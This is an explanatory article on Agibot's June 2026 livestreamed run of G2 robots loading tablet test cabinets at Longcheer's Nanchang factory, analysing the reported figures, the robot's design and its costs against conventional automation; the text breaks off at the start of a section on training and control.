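# Agibot's six-day livestreamed humanoid robot run at a Nanchang tablet factory

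## What happened in Nanchang in June 2026

From June 23 to June 28, 2026, eight robots built by the Shanghai company Agibot worked on a tablet production line in Nanchang, the capital of Jiangxi province in southeastern China. Agibot livestreamed the work. The factory belongs to Longcheer Technology, which makes tablets, phones and other devices for better-known brands. The robots were G2s, a model with two arms and a humanlike torso on a wheeled base. They worked at the end of the line, putting tablets into testing machines and taking them out. Agibot published its results on June 29, and much of the coverage outside China followed in July.

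AGIBOT (2026), as the company writes its own name, had advertised the event on June 5 with the dates, the place and links to its channels on X and YouTube. Each day's broadcast ran from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., the factory's standard working hours. 高 (2026), in *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播*, a short item for the Chinese financial outlet Caijing, passed on Agibot's figures for the opening day: 3,086 operations in 10 hours, 12 minutes and 47 seconds, all of them successful. These are the totals for the six days:

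| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Robots | 8 |
| Hours of operation | more than 64 |
| Tasks | 64,828 |
| Line output | 17,625 |
| Success rate | 99.99% |

The last four figures come from AGIBOT's June 29 announcement (2026), which gives the number of robots only as "multiple". The count of eight robots comes from 上观新闻's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026), written by a journalist from the Shanghai newspaper Jiefang Daily who visited the plant on June 24.

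Some coverage misreported the run. CNN Indonesia's headline, *Disiarkan Live Streaming, Robot Humanoid Rakit 17 Ribu Tablet!* (2026), credits the robots with assembling 17,000 tablets, but they assembled none. 朱 (2026), in *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活*, reported from the plant on the opening day for the newspaper National Business Daily that people still did the earlier production steps and the robots were used from the final tests. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the run as "24/7", but the factory worked an 11-hour day. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026) gives about 100 hours of broadcast operation, 50% more than Agibot's own total.

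### Agibot and Longcheer

Agibot, whose Chinese name is Zhiyuan, was founded in February 2023, according to Zhang (2026) in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, an article for the news service Yicai. The company works on embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. An embodied system takes in camera images and force-sensor readings and returns movements, so a mistake can mean a dropped tablet, a jammed fixture or a delay for the people working next to it.

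Agibot had six laboratory prototypes in 2023 and began mass production in August 2024. According to 上观新闻, it passed 1,000 robots in January 2025, 5,000 by the end of that year and 10,000 in March 2026. The 15,000th, a G2, left the production line on June 28, the last day of the broadcast. According to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026), co-founder Peng Zhihui later put the 20,000th in September.

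The market research firm Omdia ranked Agibot first in the world for 2025, with 5,168 humanoid robots delivered. China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) reports Omdia's estimate of about 13,000 for all makers, giving Agibot a 39% share. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) includes figures for the first half of 2026 that Agibot attributes to another research firm, Counterpoint: 9,700 robots and a 43.1% share. Agibot still led in the third quarter, but Counterpoint's estimate of its share had dropped to 28.8%, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub.

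Many of these robots are not used in factories. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third quarter's growth in shipments across the industry, and Agibot's customers include hotels and tourist sites. In July Zhan Kun, who runs Agibot's supply chain, said that manufacturing capacity was no longer the main limit on commercial adoption, and that finding more uses that pay was the harder problem. A broadcast from a customer's production line bears directly on that problem, since factories have the most repetitive work to hand over and are the buyers least willing to tolerate a machine that stops.

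Investors were presumably watching the run too. TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Agibot began preparing in July, the month after the run, to list its shares in Hong Kong, and that one investor expected new financing to delay the listing past the end of 2026. By early December, another funding round had raised the company's valuation above RMB 60 billion (more than $9 billion), according to TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026). Revenue was RMB 1.05 billion in 2025 and nearly twice that in the first half of 2026. Agibot had a good deal to gain from the June figures, though that is not evidence against them.

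Longcheer is a much larger and less visible business. It is a contract manufacturer that does most of the engineering, parts buying, assembly and testing for products that other companies choose and sell under their own brands. Because it also designs many of the devices, the industry calls it an original design manufacturer, a term that KrASIA's *Chinese smart device maker Longcheer joins wave of Hong Kong listings* explains. Longcheer's *2025 Annual Report* lists Xiaomi, Samsung, Huawei, Lenovo, Honor, OPPO and vivo among its major customers. In 2025 it shipped 152 million smartphones and had revenue of RMB 42.1 billion, with a gross margin of 8.5%. It has factories in Nanchang and Huizhou in China, and in Vietnam and India.

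Longcheer has to test tablets before they leave for the client, so the inspection section is a normal and necessary part of its lines and wasn't created for the livestream. The company also makes many models for many clients, so its lines change often. On the opening day, Li Long, who heads Longcheer's robotics department, gave these frequent changes as a reason for trying robots where conventional automation takes a long time to convert from one product to the next. The annual report, signed three months before the broadcast, already lists robots in factories as one of the company's emerging businesses.

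### The road to the June run

The G2s arrived at the plant in December 2025 and started on a secondary line, a period that 上观新闻 likens to an internship. They moved to the main line in mid-March 2026. Li Long gives the date as March 15, while 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026), from the news service of a Nanjing newspaper, gives March 16 and reports 105 days from then to the end of the broadcast.

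In mid-April, two robots worked through an eight-hour broadcast without a reported error. AGIBOT (2026) announced the installation on April 14 and said it planned to deploy 100 robots by the third quarter. By May, eight units were covering the whole tablet inspection section, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026), and the six-day run followed in June.

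Agibot's robots kept working at Longcheer after the livestream. On November 27 Agibot announced that G2s there had started fitting speaker units into devices, in addition to loading the testing machines. IT之家's *智元：精灵 G2 机器人在龙旗科技产线正式承担喇叭 BOX 安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026), an item from a Chinese technology site, quotes the company as saying that the same robot could do both jobs without custom modification. The only success rate in the item is the 99.99% from the June broadcast. It doesn't give the number of robots, the hours or the success rate for the speaker job, so it is evidence that the installation continued and expanded, but not much evidence of how well the robots do the new work. Agibot has also found another customer for the same kind of work, the phone-parts maker Lens Technology, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026).

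### Demonstration, pilot or routine production

The June run's value as evidence depends partly on whether it was a demonstration, a pilot or routine production. In a demonstration, the maker shows what its machine can do at a time, place and length it chooses, and a stoppage is mostly just embarrassing. In a pilot, a customer tries the machine in its own plant to decide whether to rely on it, usually with few units and for a limited time. The maker's engineers stay close by, and both sides expect faults and want to find them. In routine production, the plant plans its output around the machine, its own staff keep the machine running, and a stoppage costs the customer money.

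The line between a pilot and production is blurry in practice, and a company selling robots has an incentive to describe a pilot as production. Agibot has announced the move from one stage to the next several times. In July 2025 it broadcast three hours of factory work by an earlier model, the A2-W, which moved boxes of parts between assembly stations, and a commercial agreement followed. The company called that deal the shift from verifying the technology to deploying it on a large scale, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). In April 2026 Yao Maoqing, who runs Agibot's embodied AI business, said of the Nanchang installation that embodied AI was "no longer experimental". The title of the June announcement again describes a shift from demonstration to deployment. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of the stage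 Agibot had reached, and how the line worked is a better guide.

Much of the run looked like production. The tablets were going to customers, the robots worked the factory's hours, and dozens of people worked before and after them on the line. Li Long told 上观新闻 that all those people wait when the robots stop. Yao said that the broadcast was not a show and that the G2s had been doing the same work every day since March. If that is right, the livestream mainly showed work that would have happened anyway.

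In other ways, the run resembled a pilot. In the more than 100 days between mid-March and the start of the broadcast, a joint team found and fixed about 60 problems, including robots that bumped into each other after misreading their sensors and commands that got lost between machines. Li said he wished every remaining fault would appear during the broadcast, because each one brought real use a step closer. He also said that the robots could not yet learn a new job by looking at it, so engineers had to retrain the software for each one.

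Yao told reporters that in the final stage, which he calls the "deployment state", a buyer should be able to put a robot to work at once, as one drives off in a new car. The Nanchang installation did not meet this standard in June. The robots had needed about three months on a secondary line and then three more of repairs and adjustments on the main one, with engineers from both companies involved. The installation is probably best described as an advanced pilot that was already doing production work and was also used for a six-day demonstration.

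### Agibot's conclusion and the questions it raises

In its June 29 announcement, Agibot calls the broadcast "an open, real-world validation" of whether humanoid robots can get beyond staged performances and create value in a working factory. It made a stronger claim on the first day. *智元加速“部署态”规模化落地 开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖机器人作业直播*, in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报), carried Agibot's statement that the unedited, unrehearsed stream proved embodied AI was ready for large-scale use. The article appeared at 6:49 p.m. on June 23, eleven minutes before the first day's shift ended.

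Whether the totals support such a conclusion depends on what Agibot counted, who did the work when something went wrong, and who measured the results. The announcement does not define a task, and it describes the 17,625 figure as line output, while 紫牛新闻 reports it as a number of operations. At least once, a person had to separate two tablets that had stacked up after a communication fault. The totals are Agibot's own, and the announcement names no outside auditor. Longcheer, the other party in a position to check them, is both an investor in Agibot and its customer.

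## What the robots did and what counts as a task

Agibot's count of 64,828 tasks is hard to interpret without knowing what the robots did. They loaded and unloaded tablets at test stations on the line, where a cabinet runs one automatic test on each tablet. A fixture inside each cabinet, shaped to fit the tablet, holds it in position during the test.

### One tablet's path through the section

Tablets reached the inspection section on a moving belt. The eight G2s stood in a row along a narrow stretch of it, according to 上观新闻, and the work at a station went roughly like this:

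1. The robot found a tablet on the belt and picked it up.
2. It turned to the test cabinet and placed the tablet in the fixture, with what AGIBOT calls millimeter-level accuracy.
3. The robot and the cabinet exchanged signals, the cabinet's door closed and the test ran.
4. The cabinet sent back a result, and the robot took the tablet out.
5. The robot returned the tablet to the line as passed or defective and started on the next one.

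Most of this sequence comes from IT之家. The detail about the door comes from 上观新闻's account of the fault that left two tablets stacked. A cabinet didn't respond in time to a command to close its door, so the test cycle stopped and a tablet didn't roll on to the next station. The robot reported the problem, worked at other stations, and came back once the cabinet had recovered, about two minutes later. It seems that tablets traveled from station to station along the line, and that at least some robots could reach more than one cabinet.

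IT之家 describes the robot, the test equipment and the conveyor track together as the smallest working unit. This description is useful because a failure in any of the three stops work at that station. The June fault was in the communication between two machines, and the reports show no problem with the robot's arms or grippers.

Accounts differ slightly on what happened to defective tablets. 朱 reported from the factory that the robots picked them out for people to collect, while IT之家 and 上观新闻 reported that the robots sorted both good and defective tablets back onto the line. Both could be true if people then took the defective ones off the line. The reports don't give the number of cabinets or the length of each test, so it isn't clear whether a robot stood still during a test or worked at a second cabinet.

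### The four tests

In April, AGIBOT said the robots worked mainly at Multimedia Integrated Testing (MMIT) stations. For the June run, when they covered the whole inspection section, 高 lists four tests: multimedia interface, audio, radiated spurious emission and coupling. The Chinese coverage doesn't explain these tests, but all four have close equivalents across phone and tablet manufacturing.

A multimedia interface test checks the parts of a tablet that its owner sees and touches. Typically the tablet runs through a series of test images and functions while test equipment records how it responds. The test can catch dead pixels, a patch of screen that doesn't respond to touch, a faulty camera or button, or a cable that came loose during assembly.

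In an audio test, the tablet plays known sounds through its speakers and a reference microphone in the cabinet records them. The equipment then plays sounds for the tablet's own microphones to record. A recording will differ from the expected one if a speaker buzzes or plays too quietly, or if a microphone has glue in its opening. The cabinet needs a door partly to keep out factory noise.

Radiated spurious emission is radio energy that a device gives off at frequencies where it isn't supposed to transmit. All electronics leak a little, and regulators limit this leakage because it can interfere with other equipment. Manufacturers normally confirm in a laboratory that a design meets the limits. A check on the production line is used to find individual units that leak more than the design does, for instance because a metal shield is missing or a ground connection is poor.

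A coupling test measures the signals that the tablet is meant to send and receive. An antenna inside the cabinet picks up the tablet's transmissions and sends test signals back through the air, a transfer of energy that engineers call "coupling". The test therefore includes the tablet's own antenna and the contacts that connect it to the circuit board. It can detect weak Wi-Fi, or a weak mobile signal on models that have one. Both radio tests need shielding from other transmitters in the building, so an open cabinet door would spoil the measurement.

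### Handling a tablet and judging it

Much of the coverage describes the robots as inspectors. 证券时报 says they independently completed the four tests, and Zhang says they inspected more than 17,000 tablets. Shanghai Municipal Government reports that they "automatically distinguish between qualified and non-qualified products" with a 100% success rate. A reader could easily conclude that the robots look at each tablet and decide whether it is good enough to ship.

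The more detailed descriptions of the process don't support that. In IT之家's account, the robot sorts a tablet only after exchanging information with the test equipment. The cabinet tests the tablet and produces the result, and the robot moves the tablet accordingly. Three of the four tests measure sound or radio waves, which a camera can't detect. The multimedia interface test is the only one in which a robot could in principle use its cameras, to look for faults in the display.

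None of the published accounts of the run describes the robots doing this. 朱 reported that the deputy head of Longcheer's robotics business put the resolution of the camera near the gripper at about 640 by 860 pixels. The camera reads QR codes on the line and on the test machines, which tell the robot roughly where things are. It has far fewer pixels than a typical modern tablet screen, so it would be poorly suited to finding a single dead pixel.

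The robots do check whether they have positioned a tablet correctly. According to the same manager, a G2 that senses something wrong as it puts a tablet into the machine will pick the tablet up and put it down again. This check doesn't cover whether the tablet's speaker buzzes.

The 100% figure most likely means that the robots never put a tablet in the wrong group after the cabinet had returned its result. Such a mistake could send a faulty tablet to a customer. Agibot's announcement doesn't give the share of faulty tablets that get through or the share of good ones that fail, which determine how good the inspection is. Both depend mainly on the cabinets, which would run the same tests if a person loaded them. Handling can slightly affect the share of good tablets that fail, because a tablet that sits badly in its fixture may fail a test it should have passed.

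### What the two totals count

Agibot's announcement gives no unit for the smaller of its two totals, the line output of 17,625. 紫牛新闻 calls them operations, while 上观新闻 reports more than 17,000 pieces and Zhang reports more than 17,000 tablets. The choice of word matters because an operation could be almost anything.

The smaller total, 17,625 over six days, is very probably a count of tablets, loosely described as "operations". For the first day, June 23, 高 reported 3,086 operations with the Chinese measure word 件, which people use for items or pieces. The six-day total averages about 2,940 a day, so the two figures clearly belong to the same series. In a July announcement of new products, AGIBOT (2026) also put the installation's output at about 3,000 units per shift.

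Dividing 64,828 by 17,625 gives 3.68 tasks per tablet. Since the section had four tests, the natural reading is that one task is one tablet at one test station, from picking it off the belt to putting it back. This is an inference, because Agibot's announcement contains no definition. Other definitions would lead to quite different totals:

| If one task is | Tasks per tablet | Tablets that 64,828 tasks would cover |
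|---|---|---|
| One tablet through the whole section | 1 | 64,828 |
| One tablet at one station | 4 | about 16,200 |
| One loading or one unloading | 8 | about 8,100 |
| One pick or one placement | 16 | about 4,050 |

Only the second row comes near the reported 17,625.

The April broadcast offers a separate check, because the robots were working mainly at one kind of station. If a task is one tablet at one station, the numbers of tasks and tablets should have been about equal that day. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) gives 2,283 tasks in eight hours and a rate of 310 products an hour, which would make 2,480 products over the shift. These numbers are close enough, given that Agibot describes 310 an hour as a maximum. If Agibot had counted every pick and every placement as a task, 2,283 tasks would have meant only about 570 tablets,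 or 71 an hour. Agibot could have changed its definition between April and June, but neither announcement suggests that it did.

Another possible reading takes the word "operations" literally. Agibot's July announcement divides the work at a station into material collection, precision placement, equipment interfacing and finished-product return. If 17,625 were the number of visits to a station, and Agibot counted each of these steps as a task, the ratio would also be about four. But the section would then have finished only about 4,400 tablets in six days, or some 730 a day, a quarter of the output Agibot reports. The ratio should also have been almost exactly four, because each visit would include all four steps. With a success rate of 99.99%, failures couldn't explain a ratio as low as 3.68.

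The station reading doesn't fully match Agibot's total either. Four tests on each of 17,625 tablets would make 70,500 tasks, but Agibot reported 5,672 (8%) fewer. Early failures seem unlikely to explain the shortfall, even if tablets that failed one test skipped the rest. If failures were spread evenly over the four tests, about one tablet in five would have had to fail to bring the average down to 3.68 tests per tablet, which seems far too many for finished products. Longcheer might instead run one of the tests on only some of the tablets. The total would match if three tests covered every tablet and the fourth covered about two-thirds.

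People or other machines may also have loaded some of the tablets, which would be consistent with the June announcement's statement that the robots "contributed to" the line's output. But AGIBOT also counts "more than 4 production workflows", and a fifth kind of task would make the shortfall larger. The station reading is still the best available, but it explains the ratio's approximate size better than its exact value.

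The section handled roughly 17,600 tablets, and the larger total of 64,828 counts most of them several times. This is reasonable because each station requires a separate pick, insertion and return, any of which can go wrong. But the choice of total affects the success rate, since each failure lowers it almost four times as much when the total is 17,625 as when it is 64,828.

### How hard the work was

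The job was highly structured. The robots repeated the same four movements at every station. The objects were rigid, flat and nearly identical, the fixtures had a known shape, and QR codes marked where the robots had to reach. The cabinets automated the one decision that might have required judgment. If the tasks were spread evenly over the four tests, the robots carried out each kind about 16,000 times.

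Automatic loading and unloading in smartphone testing isn't new, according to Gasgoo, which says the repetitive, fixed process has attracted various automation systems over the years. Longcheer told 朱 that it uses robot arms widely in its phone and tablet test sections. Agibot has also changed how it describes the work. In June, 高's report on the broadcast called it high-precision inspection. In November, when the G2s began fitting speaker units, Agibot presented this as a move from "carrying" work, which included the testing job, to "precision" work, according to IT之家.

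Placing the tablet in the fixture is probably the hardest movement, since a small positioning error can leave the tablet crooked. Yao Maoqing told 紫牛新闻 that a real factory adds signal interference, variation between parts and changes in the pace of the line. Two tablets of the same model can differ slightly in size, and so can two fixtures. When people further up the line speed up or slow down, tablets arrive closer together or further apart, so the robot can't work to a fixed schedule.

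The surroundings change as well. Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026), a report on the April shift, describes the robots working in a cramped space at close to human speed. The joint team had to fix collisions between robots and cases where a change in the environment threw off a robot's estimate of its own position. A robot picking up tablets in an empty room would be unlikely to have either problem.

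Most of this variation is small, however. The belt, tablet and cabinet are always there, if sometimes a little early, late or out of place. The robot has to adjust to these differences thousands of times in a row, which demands reliability, but it never has to work out what to do with an unfamiliar object. AGIBOT made a similar distinction in its June announcement, conceding that traditional automation remains highly effective where processes are fixed, fast and standardized, but claiming an advantage for its robots where tasks change more often and the environment is less structured. While the line is running a single product, the testing job looks more like the first kind of work.

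It looks more like the second when the product changes, and product changes were one of Longcheer's reasons for trying robots. A new tablet model may have different dimensions and need different fixtures. Agibot says the G2 needs no custom tooling for a new model, and CnTechPost reports the company's claim that retraining takes no more than four hours. A changeover during the June broadcast would have been a good test of this, but the reports don't describe one or give the number of tablet models on the line over the six days.

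## Whether the G2 is a humanoid and whether its shape matters

The G2 has a head, two arms and a torso that bends at the waist, but it rolls on four wheels. Agibot calls it a humanoid, though it meets only some definitions of the word. The label matters for market statistics and safety rules, but Longcheer has more reason to care whether this body loads test cabinets better or more cheaply than a simpler machine would.

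### The robot's hardware

AGIBOT (2026) lists these specifications in the user manual it released on July 30, a month after the run:

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.23 to 1.80 m, adjustable |
| Base | 64 cm wide, 76 cm long, four steerable wheels |
| Weight | 185 kg |
| Each arm | 7 joints, 70 cm long, 5 kg rated payload |
| Torso | 5 joints |
| Arm repeatability | within 0.1 mm |
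| Base positioning | within 3 cm in high-precision mode |
| Top speed of base | 1.5 m per second |
| Batteries | two, lasting about 4 hours in total |

An earlier specification sheet from AGIBOT (2025) gives the same size, weight, arm payload and battery capacity, so the robots in Nanchang were probably much the same.

With seven joints, an arm can reach the same point with its elbow in several positions, which helps in a cramped space. A sensor in each joint measures twisting force, so if a tablet catches on the edge of a fixture, the robot can detect the resistance and shift the tablet instead of pressing harder. The arm ends in a standard mounting plate for robot tools, and Agibot offers several grippers and hands that fit it. A typical tablet weighs about half a kilogram, a tenth of what one arm can carry.

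Three of the torso's joints turn and tilt the waist, and the other two fold to raise or lower the body. Agibot calls these two a knee and an ankle, though the G2 can't take a step with them. The base can drive sideways as well as forward, but it needs a flat indoor floor and can't cross a ridge higher than 1.5 cm.

The base is much less precise than the arms. After moving, the robot may be 3 cm out of position, so it has to locate the cabinet with its cameras and correct the arm's path. The QR codes on the Nanchang line presumably help with this.

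The robot has a stereo camera, three fisheye cameras and a depth camera in its head, and another depth camera on each wrist. It also has two laser scanners and eight ultrasonic sensors for avoiding obstacles. According to the manual, the wrist cameras have a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels for color and 640 by 480 for depth. The color resolution is higher than the figure a Longcheer manager gave in June, but many tablet screens have at least as many pixels.

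Agibot sells the G2 with a choice of two onboard computers, and the 2025 sheet identifies the faster one as Nvidia's Jetson T5000. Neither document gives a price. *G2 Genie*, a page in Humanoid.Guide's online robot catalog, lists the robot at $200,000 but marks the entry "Not Verified". Ai Wen, a project director in Agibot's Genie business, told 证券时报 in *机器人“进厂”成本等于2年人工成本？* that the cost was about two years of labor. At Chinese factory wages, that would be a small fraction of $200,000.

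### Definitions of a humanoid

The strictest definition is in a draft robotics vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), which defines a humanoid as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". A note adds that moving includes traveling on lower limbs, and the draft defines a leg as something that propels the robot through intermittent contact with the ground. The G2's folding supports never touch the ground, so the robot does not meet this definition.

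By ISO's definitions, the G2 is a wheeled robot and a mobile manipulator, which is one or more arms on a moving base. It also seems to qualify as an industrial robot, the category that includes the arms in car plants, because ISO (2021) allows industrial robots to be mounted on a mobile platform.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, is less strict about legs. Its *Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a robot with a humanlike appearance, "typically" including two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, so a robot on wheels could qualify. But the IFR also expects a humanoid to work in an environment designed for people "without the need to adapt it". The Nanchang installation doesn't clearly meet that condition, since the robots used QR codes and exchanged data with the test cabinets.

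A study group at the engineering society IEEE decided not to define "humanoid" (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). The group reasoned that requiring any particular feature, such as legs or a head, would make the category too narrow to be useful, while accepting every robot with some humanlike feature would make it too broad. It suggests rating all robots on separate scales instead.

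On the group's example scale for handling objects, the G2 would reach the top level, 4, because it has two jointed arms that can work in the same space. On the scale for movement, it would be at level 1, which covers mobile robots that stay upright when switched off. For a factory, these ratings are more informative than the word "humanoid" because they distinguish the G2's person-like ability to handle a tablet from its cart-like movement.

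The G2 rests on four wheels, which make it less of a humanoid but easier to use on a flat factory floor. A two-legged robot has to balance all the time and may fall on someone if it loses power, and Prather and Keller identify stability as the critical bottleneck for humanoids. ISO is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. The standard presumably wouldn't cover the G2, because its wheels keep it upright without active balancing.

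Market counts use the term "humanoid" even more loosely. Omdia's 2025 total, which AGIBOT (2026) publicized in January, counts all 5,168 of the company's robots as humanoids. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT makes its U.S. debut with more than 5,100 robots shipped* (2026) objected that this includes wheeled machines. By December 2025, Agibot had built 3,588 two-legged robots and 1,412 of its wheeled G-Series, which the publication classes as mobile manipulators. Without the G-Series, Agibot's share of the world total would fall from 39% to a little under a third, though the true figure would depend on how many wheeled robots from other makers were also counted.

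In a press release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the IFR estimated that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025, far below Omdia's 13,000. "Full-size" means taller than 140 cm, which the G2 is when it stands up straight. The release doesn't mention legs as a condition.

### The argument for a humanlike body

The case for putting a robot like the G2 in a factory has four steps:

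1. Companies lay out their factories for human bodies.
2. The products they make change often.
3. Conventional automation is slow and expensive to convert to a new product.
4. A general-purpose robot that fits human workstations is therefore worth its price.

Agibot relies heavily on the argument that a human-like robot fits workplaces built for people. According to the manual, the G2's posture is so close to a person's that a workplace needs no modification, which lowers the cost of installing it. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) is more cautious, saying that a robot with a human form could have an advantage "to the extent that" the surroundings suit the human body.

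The Nanchang line supports this only in part. The human shape saved Longcheer some rebuilding, because the robots fit into a narrow space beside the belt and could change their height and turn at the waist to reach both belt and cabinet at positions convenient for a person. But the robots also needed a data connection to do what a human worker does by looking, such as checking whether a cabinet door is open. Ai Wen told 证券时报 that the team had changed the communication system so that each robot could read the state of the cabinets and the belt in real time. He said that fitting the robots into the factory's existing automation was a bigger challenge than the technology itself, because the two kinds of system handle faults differently.

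Much of the G2's body also has no obvious use in this job. Its face is a 6.3-inch screen for showing expressions, and its microphones are for conversation. Ai Wen described the work as four movements (grasp, turn, place, turn), and a single arm can do all of them. A second arm could save time by taking out a finished tablet while the first holds the next one, but the accounts of the run don't describe the robots working this way.

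Agibot also sells a simpler machine, the G2 Air. AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils New Generation of Embodied AI Robots and Models* describes it as a single arm on a mobile base, with seven joints, a 3 kg payload and a reach of 75 to 80 cm. These specifications suggest it could lift a tablet and probably reach from a belt to a nearby cabinet. Neither company has published the heights and distances needed to determine whether it could reach every fixture in Nanchang.

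### Product changes and mixed lines

The main source for the second and third steps is Li Long of Longcheer, who gave slow changeovers as a reason for trying robots. According to 证券时报, he also said that conventional equipment is rigid and works poorly when a line has to test several kinds of tablet mixed together. He thinks the G2 fills this gap because it can handle several different testing steps. Li knows the plant's needs better than any outsider, but Longcheer has invested in Agibot and so has an interest in the robot's success.

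A mixed line is more demanding than a line that changes often. Two tablets in a row may differ in size, so the machine has to recognize each one and adjust its grip, whereas on a line with ordinary changeovers, all the tablets between changeovers are the same.

The rest of the station also has to suit each tablet model, however. A fixture that fits one tablet may not hold another, and the cabinet needs the right test program. Longcheer would have to use adjustable fixtures, or keep different cabinets for different models and have the robot take each tablet to the right one. The G2 would suit the second arrangement because it can turn and move between cabinets. The coverage of the June run doesn't report any mixing of models, so Li's strongest reason for wanting the robots hasn't been publicly tested.

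Agibot claims that retraining takes no more than four hours, and it has published other setup times. Leitech (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports the company's claim that calibrating a robot to its surroundings can take as little as 15 minutes. The first robot at Longcheer took four months to go from arrival to full integration. The second took a week, but that was for a job that engineers had already worked out. A completely new job might take closer to four months.

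Ai Wen's account also fits poorly with the argument from change. He conceded that embodied AI's intelligence was still at a very early stage, but said this didn't prevent commercial use in structured factory settings, because the procedures are relatively fixed and Agibot already had enough data on the four movements. Fixed procedures also make a job suitable for conventional automation. Longcheer's case for the G2 depends on the tablets varying while the movements stay the same, which is plausible but is a much narrower claim than general-purpose ability.

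### Simpler machines that could do the job

"Conventional automation" can mean different kinds of machines. A purpose-built loader might slide along a rail above the cabinets and lift tablets with suction cups. It can be very fast, but its parts may suit only one size of tablet. A robot arm bolted to the floor is much more adaptable, and ISO defines an industrial robot as reprogrammable and multipurpose. Li's criticism of rigid equipment applies much more to the loader than to an arm with a camera.

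The machines would probably differ as follows:

| Machine | A new tablet model | A new job or layout |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built loader | New parts and settings | Often a new machine |
| Fixed arm with camera | New program or training, perhaps a new gripper | Staff must move and reinstall it, then reprogram it |
| One arm on a mobile base | Same as the fixed arm | It can drive to the new station, but needs a new program or training |
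| G2 | Same as the fixed arm | As above, with adjustable height and a second arm |

The G2's body gives it no clear advantage in the middle column. It adjusts to a new tablet using its cameras, force sensors, gripper and software, all of which engineers can put on an ordinary arm. That arm would also avoid the 3 cm positioning error of the G2's base. The body starts to matter in the last column, where the work moves somewhere else or needs two hands.

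Independent engineering opinion mostly favors conventional machines for a job like this one. The IFR doesn't expect humanoids to compete with traditional industrial robots on speed, precision, reliability or repeatability. When the federation released *Humanoid Robots*, its then president, Takayuki Ito, said that humanoids would complement existing types of robot and were not expected to replace them. The IFR's members include makers of conventional robots, so it isn't neutral. But Prather and Keller reach a similar conclusion from a standards perspective, and AGIBOT concedes the point for fixed, high-speed work.

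A measured comparison would be better evidence than these general judgments, but neither Agibot nor Longcheer appears to have published one in which a G2 and a conventional machine load the same cabinets. Such a test would need to include installation and changeover time as well as speed, because the conventional loader would be faster but the G2 would be quicker to change over. Agibot's benchmark is a human worker, and Ai Wen put the G2 at 80 to 90% of a person's efficiency. Longcheer can use that figure to judge whether a robot can replace a worker at the station, but not whether the G2 is the right robot to buy.

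### Whether generality is worth its price

The buyer of a general-purpose robot pays for abilities that the robot may not use in its current job. At a test station in Nanchang, the G2 doesn't use most of its lifting capacity or, if it stays at one station, its ability to drive. The buyer benefits from these abilities only if the robot later does other work. G2s began fitting speakers at Longcheer in November, which is the best evidence so far that they can switch to other work, though it doesn't show how much engineering the move required.

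The best argument for the G2 here is manufacturing scale. A company may build only a handful of a particular tablet loader, and each new design needs its own engineers, whereas Agibot can build the same robot for thousands of customers. Prather and Keller allow that scale could eventually give humanoids better performance for the money than purpose-built machines. In 2025 the IFR objected that makers produced humanoids only in small numbers, and Agibot's growth since then has weakened that objection.

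Price is still a problem, however. Leitech reports that a humanoid in an electronics plant takes longer to pay for itself than an industrial arm. The IFR's September 2026 release still lists the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry, as an obstacle to wider use. Ai Wen said Agibot currently cares more about getting robots into real workplaces, where they collect data, than about profit. This gives Agibot a reason to place a G2 at a station where a cheaper machine would do, and a customer may benefit if Agibot charges less as a result.

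### A station that never changes and one that changes every week

Suppose a line runs six 11-hour days a week, as in June, and a changeover takes four working hours with a G2 (Agibot's figure) and two full days with a purpose-built loader (an assumption).

The case for the G2 is weak if Longcheer knows in advance that the station will test the same tablet for a year. Over some 3,400 hours of work, the loader would lose 18 more hours than the G2, but it would need to be only about 0.5% faster to make up for this. A machine designed for a single movement should manage that easily, and it has no batteries to change. A fixed arm would also be a sensible choice. The G2 could still be useful if the factory needed a machine quickly, or wanted one that could roll aside so a person could take over during a fault. Longcheer also may not know in advance that a product will last a year.

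If the product changes every week, the G2 has 62 hours of working time left and the loader has 44. The loader would now have to be about 41% faster to match the G2's output. Even then, the extra speed might not help, because a station can't load tablets faster than the rest of the line delivers them or the cabinets test them. The G2 is clearly the better choice here if the four-hour figure is accurate and staff can change the fixtures just as quickly.

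An ordinary arm with the same cameras and software should also be ready in about four hours, though, and would probably cost less. Weekly changes are a good argument for flexible control, which doesn't require a humanlike body. The G2 would have an advantage over the arm if each new product also brought changes such as a test at another height, a moved cabinet or a part that takes two hands to fit.

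## How the robots were trained and controlled

The G2's main advantage over a fixed machine is flexible control, which depends on its software. Agibot's researchers have published detailed descriptions of their training methods, but they tested those methods on an older robot doing other jobs. For the tablet line, the company has listed the main components but hasn't explained how it combined them.

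### From camera image to arm movement

In a system of the kind Agibot describes, one cycle at a test station works roughly like this:

1. Software uses data from the cameras and force sensors to estimate where the tablet, the fixture and the arm are.
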